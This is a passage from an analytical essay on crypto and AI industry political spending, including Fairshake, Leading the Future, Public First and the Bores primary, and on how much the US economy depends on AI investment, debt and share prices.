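Support among House Democrats also barely moved, from 71 votes for FIT21 before the 2024 election to 78 for the Clarity Act after it. Three of the 18 Democratic senators who voted for the stablecoin law had benefited from Fairshake's spending in 2024: Gallego, Slotkin, and Adam Schiff, who won the seat Porter had sought. Without those three, the law would still have had 65 votes. Neither Gallego nor Slotkin voted to advance the Clarity Act, though Gallego had supported it in committee. A fuller test of the spending's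 effect on votes would follow members through several votes and allow for their earlier opinions, as Ferguson and colleagues did for banks. Many of the candidates Fairshake supported already agreed with it. Crypto groups spent nearly $8 million to help Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, in his 2026 Senate primary, but he had long been an ally of the industry in the House.

The 2026 elections came close to repeating the Ohio experiment. Fairshake spent $166 million, more than any other corporate-backed federal super PAC, according to NDTV Profit. Brown ran again, for Ohio's other Senate seat, and crypto groups spent $64 million to defeat him, $56.5 million of it from Fairshake. He won by about 4 points, although the industry had spent $24 million more than in 2024, when he lost. The national mood therefore probably decided both races. Democrats were well ahead across the country in 2026, and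 Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brown also campaigned on voters' unease about data centers.

Fairshake had won 29 of its 34 races by the day after the election, but a group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve to be called. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Juliana Stratton won a Senate seat in Illinois although crypto groups had spent about $10 million against her in the Democratic primary (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*).

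However, the money may have had most effect by making lawmakers afraid, which election results cannot measure. In August 2024, with several Democratic senators at risk of losing their seats, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, told crypto supporters that he wanted to pass a bill by the end of the year. Even Brown softened his tone in 2026, saying that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Both may have been courting the millions of Americans who own cryptocurrency as much as trying to avoid Fairshake's opposition. White expects lawmakers to be less afraid of the group now.

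Another explanation for the slow response is that the disaster was small. FTX ruined some of its customers but cost most voters nothing, so Congress faced little pressure to act. An industry with little economic weight can escape new rules without spending anything on politics, because its failures do not hurt enough people.

It is also debatable whether the new rules are weak. Before the 2025 law, American stablecoin issuers faced only a patchwork of state rules. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that depended on a companion token instead of a reserve of dollars, fell from $1 to almost nothing in a few days in May 2022. Cornelli and colleagues put the total loss across cryptocurrencies in the following weeks at over $450 billion, more than twice the loss after FTX. Under the 2025 law, an American issuer could not sell such a coin as a payment stablecoin. The law is stricter than what came before, although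 critics such as Dayen call it light-touch. It would have done nothing about FTX, which was an exchange.

The Clarity Act is harder to judge. Coinbase argued that tens of millions of Americans were buying products that nobody clearly supervised, and the bill's rule on customers' assets addressed what Bankman-Fried had done. Opponents thought the bill would move the industry to a smaller and more lenient regulator than Gensler's SEC. Its failure denied the industry a law it wanted and also left customers without a federal statute written to prevent another FTX.

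Supporters of both bills made the same arguments about growth that banks make, even though the crypto industry was small. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as the Banking Committee's chairman, warned in 2025 that developers would be "pushed offshore". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that stablecoins would increase demand for government debt because issuers would hold so much of it as reserves. He was predicting economic importance that the industry did not yet have. Banks had a stronger version of the argument, which they used against crypto. Community bankers opposed the Clarity Act because it would have let crypto companies pay rewards on stablecoins, which could draw away the deposits that fund loans to farmers and small businesses.

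## How much of the economy now depends on AI

AI companies have far more economic weight than crypto companies, which had plenty of political money but little economic weight, though how much depends on the measure. Five large American technology companies expected to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other big projects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. That is a little over 2% of US GDP. Much of the money pays for data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems.

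The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that data centers and their chips and power systems will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That spending would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than in the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms. A new rule that cut it by a tenth would lower investment by about 0.36% of GDP a year, but US output would fall by less because much of the equipment is imported.

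### Growth and the dispute over imports

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to the government's second estimate, published on 25 November. The first estimate was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending and stronger business investment, especially in AI and software. Spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8% (Reuters, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026). In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

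The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) had also put growth at 4.3% in its initial estimate for the third quarter of 2025. In that quarter, spending by American households and businesses grew at 3.0%, more slowly than GDP. In the 2026 quarter, it grew at 5.8%. GDP grew much more slowly than that because a good deal of the money was spent on imports.

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians estimate it by adding up what everyone buys:

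GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because C, I and G already include goods produced in other countries. An imported chip for a data center is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so its net effect on GDP is zero.

Suppose a company builds a data center for $100. Analysts estimate that about three-quarters of the cost, or $75, goes to computers, chips and other equipment. The other $25 pays for the building and the electrical work. Suppose also that $60 of the equipment is imported. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so GDP rises by $40. If the whole economy grew by $200 that year, an economist who counts only the investment will credit AI with half of the growth, while one who also subtracts the imports will credit it with a fifth.

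Growth also measures only changes. If the company builds an identical data center the next year, investment stays at $100 and adds nothing to growth, so AI companies can keep contributing to growth only by spending more each year. If the company builds none, GDP falls by $40, much less than the $100 drop in investment.

This choice of method explains most of the disagreement about 2025. In one widely repeated calculation, AI accounted for 92% of growth. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, co-wrote an analysis that put AI-related spending at 39% of growth in the first nine months. 余, in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*, reports a similar count by the magazine Barron's, at 37% for the same months, although the categories it covered made up only about 8% of GDP. Neither count subtracted imports. Joseph Politano, an independent analyst, subtracted them and found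 that AI contributed 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth, or about 9%. Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference.

Zero can be right only if almost all of the increase in spending went on imports, which is possible if companies were mainly filling buildings they had already started. The high estimates may be too high even before accounting for imports. Rubinton told The Spokesman-Review that 39% was probably the maximum, because the total included software, computers and research that had nothing to do with AI. Software made the largest single contribution in the Barron's count.

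AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. The belief that AI was carrying the economy took hold in early 2025, when companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs and overall growth looked weak. When growth is weak, even a steady contribution from AI makes up a large share of it. By the third quarter, when GDP was growing quickly, the share in the Barron's count had fallen to 14%.

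The deduction for imports was unusually large in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment grew at a rate of 16.1%, but trade took 3.21 points off growth, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). Since GDP still grew at a rate of 4.3%, spending inside the United States must have added about 7.5 points. The analysis firm Euler estimated that imports of AI-related equipment alone took off about 1.5 points, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Chips, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of all American imports in the quarter.

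Imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points from growth, but the same equipment added about 1.5 points when statisticians counted it as investment or unsold stock, so the two entries cancel out. Kommersant therefore misread the accounts when it concluded that AI investment was holding growth back. The estimate is more useful for correcting figures that leave out imports. If AI spending appeared to add 2.5 points to growth, for instance, its true contribution would be about one point. The quarter may not be typical, because companies were hurrying to buy solar cells and similar products for data centers before a 15% tariff took effect on 4 December.

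*AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve described AI investment as a significant driver of American growth in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise credits it with supporting global growth. Neither description gives a percentage. Rubinton, whose estimate was among the higher ones, did not think AI was "propping up the economy".

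The larger numbers still influenced the political debate, because President Trump's advisers cited them as a reason not to obstruct AI with regulation. As long as officials believe a figure that overstates the country's dependence on AI companies, those companies benefit from it. British banks, by contrast, lost influence once officials stopped believing their warnings about lending.

### What AI spending displaces

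Even the figures that allow for imports may overstate how much the economy depends on AI, because AI projects compete with other projects for workers and money. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and that businesses in some areas cannot find construction workers. Real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Interest rates have also gone up, and the Bank of England thinks AI projects' demand for capital may be one reason.

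If companies built fewer data centers, some of the workers and money would go elsewhere. A safety rule that slowed construction over several years would give other builders time to hire the workers, whereas a crash would put them all out of work at once, probably when nobody else wanted to build. Estimates of what a crash would cost are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a rule, although a company opposing the rule has an incentive to treat the two as the same.

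Jobs contribute least to the AI industry's economic importance. About three-quarters of a data center's cost is equipment, much of it made in Asia. The remaining quarter of the $700 billion in spending would be $175 billion. If every $250,000 of that supported one worker for a year, which is a guess, it would employ 700,000 people, or about 0.4% of American workers. This estimate is generous, since not all of the $700 billion is for data centers or for sites in the United States. By comparison, one American in six worked in the car industry or in jobs connected with it in 1966.

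### Share prices and household wealth

AI's weight is much greater in the stock market. Technology and chip companies make up 31% of the value of American shares, according to *Se upp i globalfonderna*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on the OECD's December 2026 outlook. Before the 2008 crisis, all financial companies together made up just over a fifth of the S&P 500. The comparison is loose, because some technology companies would do well without AI.

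AI companies produced more than 80% of the gains in American share prices in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, took the figure from a report published that November, so the figure cannot cover the whole year. The institute also says shares make up nearly 30% of American households' net worth. On these figures, a 10% fall in technology and chip shares would lower the whole market by about 3% and household wealth by a little under 1%.

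The losses would fall very unevenly. *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (Nersisyan and Wray, 2026) quotes Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 1% of Americans own half of all shares. About 135,000 households, the top 0.1%, hold $13.7 trillion, while the 115 million households in the bottom 90% hold $7.1 trillion. If both groups owned a typical mix of shares, the same 10% fall would cost the average household in the bottom 90% about $1,900 and the average household in the top 0.1% about $3 million.

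This is a problem for the theory that voters protect a central industry because they own part of it, since most voters own too little. But rich households do much of the country's spending, so a fall in their wealth would hurt shops and restaurants. Reuters attributed most of the growth in consumer spending to households with higher incomes, whose wealth had grown with the stock market. Wages can't explain that growth, because the total wage bill had risen only 0.6% after inflation over the year, by The National Memo's calculation.

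Nersisyan and Wray compare this with the 1920s, when growth also relied on investment and spending by the rich. Their paper is openly polemical, and the 1929 crash did so much damage partly because banks lacked the deposit insurance they have now. Their point about spending is more widely accepted. In January 2026 Tom Barkin, the president of the Richmond Fed, named AI and wealthy consumers as the economy's two engines. AI shares account for much of the recent gain in wealth, so AI investment and spending by the wealthy could fall together.

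### Borrowing

The largest technology companies used to pay for most of their data centers from profits, but they now borrow heavily. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, its first to examine this financing in detail. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This was about 31% of all debt issued over the same period by financially strong companies outside finance, compared with less than 6% in 2023.

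The Bank of England's figure looks much lower, at about 8%, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). But it covers only bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud computing businesses. The Bank expects these bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026. The Fed's figure also includes borrowing by other companies, and is a share of a total that excludes banks and other financial firms.

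AI-related debt is still modest compared with mortgage debt in 2008. The Fed estimates that investors hold more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing, or about 3.5% of GDP. In 2008, Americans owed more than $10 trillion in home mortgages, or about 70% of GDP. The AI figure leaves out private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), which is harder to measure.

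It also leaves out promises that do not count as debt. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet. They have committed another $2 trillion or more through guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for something, such as electricity, even if it doesn't use it. In one common kind of guarantee, a large company promises a lender that a smaller company's chips will keep a certain value. If the lender expects the chips to be worth $50 when the loan ends and they sell for $20, the large company pays the $30 difference.

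The resulting total of more than $3 trillion is a maximum. The companies will use much of what they have agreed to pay for, and the Fed cautions that the total is not directly comparable with debt. The guarantees are more worrying than the leases because the same conditions would trigger all of them. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, chips would lose value everywhere, and the guarantors would have to pay just as their own sales were falling.

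Large companies also hold more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, many of which are their customers. If a chip maker invests $10 in a start-up that spends the $10 on the chip maker's products, the chip maker has made a sale, but no outside customer has paid for anything. In a November speech, the Fed's Michael Barr said that these investments are a small part of the large companies' assets but critical for the companies receiving them, which will eventually have to replace the money with revenue (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

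Investors already distinguish between the two groups. Credit default swaps, which AIG sold before 2008, insure against a borrower's default. In October 2026 the yearly price of insuring Oracle's debt this way rose above 3% of the amount insured, more than double its level in January. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the price reached almost 12%. The Bank of Russia calculated that this implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России не исключил риск схлопывания ИИ-пузыря в мире* (2026). The real chance is probably lower, since sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

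High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskiest parts of the debt, but the largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, the funds that lend to them, and utilities. Barr's March estimate of the cuts in bank capital implies that one of the main rules requires these banks to hold about $1 trillion in capital. If they lost a tenth of the exposure, they would lose about a tenth of that capital, which would hurt but would not make them insolvent.

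### The selloff and what a crash might cost

AI shares fell in late 2026. Investors had worried for months about the borrowing and about whether AI products would earn enough to justify it. On 12 November a personal scandal led Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies use. According to Okaz's *تحذير من مخاطر تفاقم موجة البيع بأسواق الأسهم العالمية* (2026), technology shares fell around the world again on 4 December, after Huang testified to Congress and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had missed its revenue targets.

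iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reported that some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies have shelved some planned bond sales. On 26 November, the Bank of England judged that the effects on other markets had been limited. American consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October, and households saved more. One month of data is weak evidence, especially with prices 3.8% higher than a year earlier.

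Barr said a crash would reduce growth because companies would invest less and people who had lost wealth would spend less. He was not very worried about direct losses on AI debt, because there is still not much of it. He was more concerned about hedge funds, whose borrowing is at its highest level since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. If share prices fell sharply, lenders could demand their money back and force the funds to sell other assets, which would push those prices down too.

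The OECD estimates that an AI-driven crash combined with higher energy prices would lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* (2026). The OECD otherwise expects growth of 3.3% in 2027, so the world economy would slow but not shrink. By comparison, output fell by a median of about 6% after 2008 in the OECD member countries that had banking crises. The scenario's figures are global averages, so the United States might do considerably worse. They also include the effect of higher energy prices, so AI would cause only part of the slowdown.

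Models like this can miss how a crisis spreads, and many officials underestimated the danger of mortgage losses in 2007. The Fed's report compares AI with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than anyone needed. Share prices collapsed and many of the companies went bankrupt, but the American recession of 2001 was mild. American banks came through the bust largely intact, which is the main reason to expect AI losses to do less harm than mortgage losses did.

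### How AI's weight differs from the banks'

| | Largest American banks, 2008–2010 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the economy gets from them | Credit for households and businesses | Investment spending and share wealth |
| Size | Assets of the six largest equal to about 63% of GDP | Investment above 2% of GDP; technology and chip companies 31% of the stock market |
| Who is hurt first if they fail | Borrowers everywhere, including sound ones | Builders, suppliers, shareholders and lenders |
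| How far others could replace them quickly | Hardly at all in a panic | Partly, if the decline is gradual |

In 2008, every other business needed banks every day, and the banks were all in danger at once. AI companies mostly buy from other businesses, so if they failed, those businesses would lose orders but not the ability to pay their staff. That could change if companies come to rely on AI to run their operations, but the OECD found that in most of the countries it studied, less than 10% of people use generative AI daily for work.

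Each kind of dependence gives an industry different leverage. The leverage that comes from dependence on credit is strongest in an emergency. It forced Congress to rescue the banks within weeks, and fear of a similar collapse helped HSBC avoid a guilty plea. AI companies have only a little of this protection, and it mostly covers their lenders. If CoreWeave defaulted, a government worried about the financial system could support banks or insurers and let CoreWeave fail. New owners could then buy its data centers cheaply and keep running them.

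A company that plans to spend billions next year can warn that a rule would make it spend less or build in another country. This warning is most persuasive during a boom, when growth figures look good and officials credit the industry for them. Imports weaken it, because canceling a data center would reduce US output only by the part that Americans would have produced. The warning is also of little use after a crash, when investment has already fallen, as Block argued about depressions.

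Share prices can respond within minutes of an announcement, so officials see the apparent cost of a rule long before anyone can measure its benefits. This can discourage regulation even if companies make no threats. But investors may be reacting to many things at once, and lawmakers can ignore a drop in share prices, as Congress did in 1966 when GM's shares were falling.

Jobs give an industry influence over particular members of Congress, as they did for regional banks in 2018. Data centers give the AI industry little of this influence because they employ many people during construction but few afterwards.

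The timing of a disaster would therefore matter a great deal. Unlike the 2008 crisis, an AI disaster might not involve a collapse of investment. It might be a cyberattack, which 43% of the market contacts in the Fed's survey named as a risk to the financial system. If it happened while companies were still building data centers at full speed, officials would have to decide how strictly to regulate an industry whose investment they still hoped to keep.

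## AI super PACs and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections before any AI disaster had occurred. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a network with $100 million behind it, modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake (Fortune, 2025). A rival network that wanted stricter rules followed within months. The AI industry has both economic weight and political money, so no one could tell from a weak AI law alone which of the two had mattered.

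### How Leading the Future works

Donors give mainly to a central super PAC, also called Leading the Future, which passes money to three other groups. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Build American AI, a nonprofit, runs issue advertisements. In 2025 the central committee gave each group $5 million, according to NOTUS. Separate groups let the same donors support candidates from both parties without tying any candidate to a committee that also works for the other party.

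Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the nonprofit can keep its donors secret. Its advertisements may praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

Leading the Future announced that its whole network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while the central committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference was probably money for the nonprofit. Some may have been pledges, since Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the network had $70 million on hand and tens of millions more in commitments.

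Four people gave $12.5 million each, almost all of the $50.3 million. They were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had also funded Fairshake, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna. Other donors to the network included the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

The network mainly aims to replace state AI laws with a single federal framework. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argued that leadership in AI would define the country's economic growth and national security. They were using instrumental power to spread the belief that slowing the industry down would do the country too much harm, and structural power depends on that belief.

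### Meta's committees and Public First

Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept its political money separate by funding two new super PACs, Jenkins (2025) reported in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California covered that state, and the American Technology Excellence Project covered the rest of the country. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state races in 2026 because states were writing most of the AI laws. A Meta-backed committee put more than $1.2 million into state primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That is a large sum for a seat in a state legislature, though it would be small for a US Senate race.

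The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party (Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The AI developer Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

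Anthropic (2026) restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and ruled out using them to influence any candidate's election, though many news outlets assumed that the company was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company first disclosed the restriction after reporters asked whether the February gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. The article suggested that the confusion had helped Public First, because politicians believed it had more money for elections than it did.

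The restriction may matter less than it appears. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him. Such an advertisement does not necessarily count as campaigning under tax rules. Anthropic's staff could also give to the super PACs as individuals. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and several employees gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter.

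Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor. It had given about a quarter of the $80 million the group raised by the end of June, and its share was no more than 40% after its second gift. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the share at half of $80 million, which is too high because CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the group had raised that amount before the second gift.

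The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both support some safeguards, such as protecting children online, and Carson told CNBC that he could accept a federal law overriding state laws if it were comprehensive. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for customers, staff and investors, so it is hard to separate their policy views from their rivalry. Divisions among the banks made it easier for Britain to adopt ring-fencing after 2008, and a divided AI industry may be less able to resist new rules.

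### Lobbying in Washington

Companies also lobby members of Congress after they are elected. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025.

These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbied, and Meta also has large interests in privacy, competition and children's safety. They leave out lobbying in state capitals, where OpenAI and the firm Andreessen Horowitz worked hard against AI safety rules, according to Birnbaum. Still, Leading the Future spent more on one congressional primary than either OpenAI or Anthropic spent on a year of federal lobbying.

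### The campaign against Alex Bores

That primary was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. One of its early advertisements warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which one of the network's donors had co-founded.

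Bores's supporters in the AI world spent more than twice as much. Public First spent about $13 million according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, or $15 million according to NDTV Profit. The lower figure fits *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which found from official filings that the two networks together had spent $21.3 million on the race. The higher figure may include spending outside the super PACs. Two smaller groups, one funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, added nearly $6 million.

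On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. Lasher would have been a strong candidate even without Leading the Future's attacks on Bores. Retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores.

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the vote. But Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, while the chance of anyone else winning fell from 29% to about 1%. Bores may therefore have gained mainly because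 weaker candidates faded. He also had about $19 million of advertising supporting him.

The result did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a national halt to data center construction. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

### Results in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
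|---|---|---|
| Aim | One federal framework in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards, keeping state laws unless a federal law is comprehensive |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, for policy and education work only |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Part spent on congressional primaries | About $27 million | About $23 million |
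| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit published the totals and win counts while two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. The totals add up to $117 million, but *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The lower figure covers only direct spending on federal races. Leading the Future's spending on state elections and the issue advertising paid for by both networks' nonprofits probably account for most of the gap.

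Leading the Future's 85% success rate, like Fairshake's, is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 had been certain to win and the other eight had even chances, we would expect 44 victories without the network's help. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

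They did poorly in those races. The industry's largest spending was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Leading the Future also spent more than $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

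Public First had mixed results too. It helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each led work on a major state AI law. In Florida, it spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed. Several other Republicans it backed also lost in a bad year for their party, so Public First's lower success rate doesn't mean voters disliked its cause.

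Elon Musk spent over $445 million, according to NDTV Profit, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of it went to help Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat. Musk owns an AI company, but he was supporting a party more than a policy on AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to politics, mostly for Republicans, which is more than twice the $50 million they eventually put into Leading the Future.

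This spending was still small for such a large industry. For every dollar the two networks spent, the five largest technology investors planned to spend about $6,000 on AI infrastructure and other big projects in 2026.

### Wins in primaries and fear among lawmakers

Money probably has the most effect in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters barely know them. Leading the Future reasoned the same way, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates the group supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. It is unclear how many of the winners needed its help.

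*Election results*, White's election-night count of crypto and AI money, found that crypto and AI groups had achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but that 28% of the money, or $37.6 million, had gone to the losing side. The donors evidently did much better in cheap contests than in expensive ones, partly because AI groups sometimes funded both sides of an expensive contest.

Several observers expect the victories to influence legislation. Paul Jorgensen, who co-wrote the study linking bank donations to Democrats' votes on the Dodd-Frank Act, told The Texas Tribune in 2026 that AI super PACs would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favors stricter campaign finance rules, told Scripps News that the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office. Jorgensen's research makes his prediction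 plausible, but nobody can test it until the new members have voted on AI.

Some beneficiaries have already disappointed the network. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed the importance of protecting American innovation, but he may have held that view before the network supported him.

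The attack on Bores may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at him. Transformer compared it with Fairshake's 2024 campaign against Sherrod Brown. The effects of both campaigns on lawmakers who were not attacked are equally hard to measure.

The limited evidence available mostly suggests that the warning did not work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized super PAC money during his campaign for the state senate, and won. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue much more than they feared pro-AI spending.

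Leading the Future also did little to sustain the threat. The money it had saved, reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), seemed to point to heavier spending in the fall. But it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). It finished the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028.

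The Bores race had also led some of the super PAC's donors to pull back. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said he would not donate again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may still help the industry stop a law, which is easier than passing one. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry with a few dozen reliable allies can often block it or win concessions. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which would take the same 60 votes. If Congress does nothing, those laws remain in force.

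### The backlash against data centers

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Three-quarters said they would oppose a new one in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures restricting data centers or related facilities.

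Respondents to such questions can name any number of major factors, so the 56% figure does not mean that data centers decided most votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Most Republican voters opposed having a data center nearby and still voted Republican.

An August survey of 1,000 adults gives somewhat better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article in The Conversation by the survey's researchers, reports that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. The survey cannot show whether the opposition or the support came first. Some people may have turned against data centers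 because Democrats they already liked were campaigning against them.

The backlash was also not mainly about the risks that AI safety laws address. Asked for their reasons, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI and the industry. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction without regulating AI systems.

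The super PACs' advertising made the industry's political influence easier to attack, as Andrews showed in South Carolina. It also drew attention to AI policy, which makes quiet politics harder. Voters would have disliked a noisy building or a higher electricity bill without the advertising.

The election results weigh against the claim that economic importance protects an industry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centers are being built, on platforms that included hard-line positions against them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced a pause on new permits but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who dismissed it as a pause in name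 only. Block expected voters to punish politicians who drove investment away, but many voters in these states wanted less of it.

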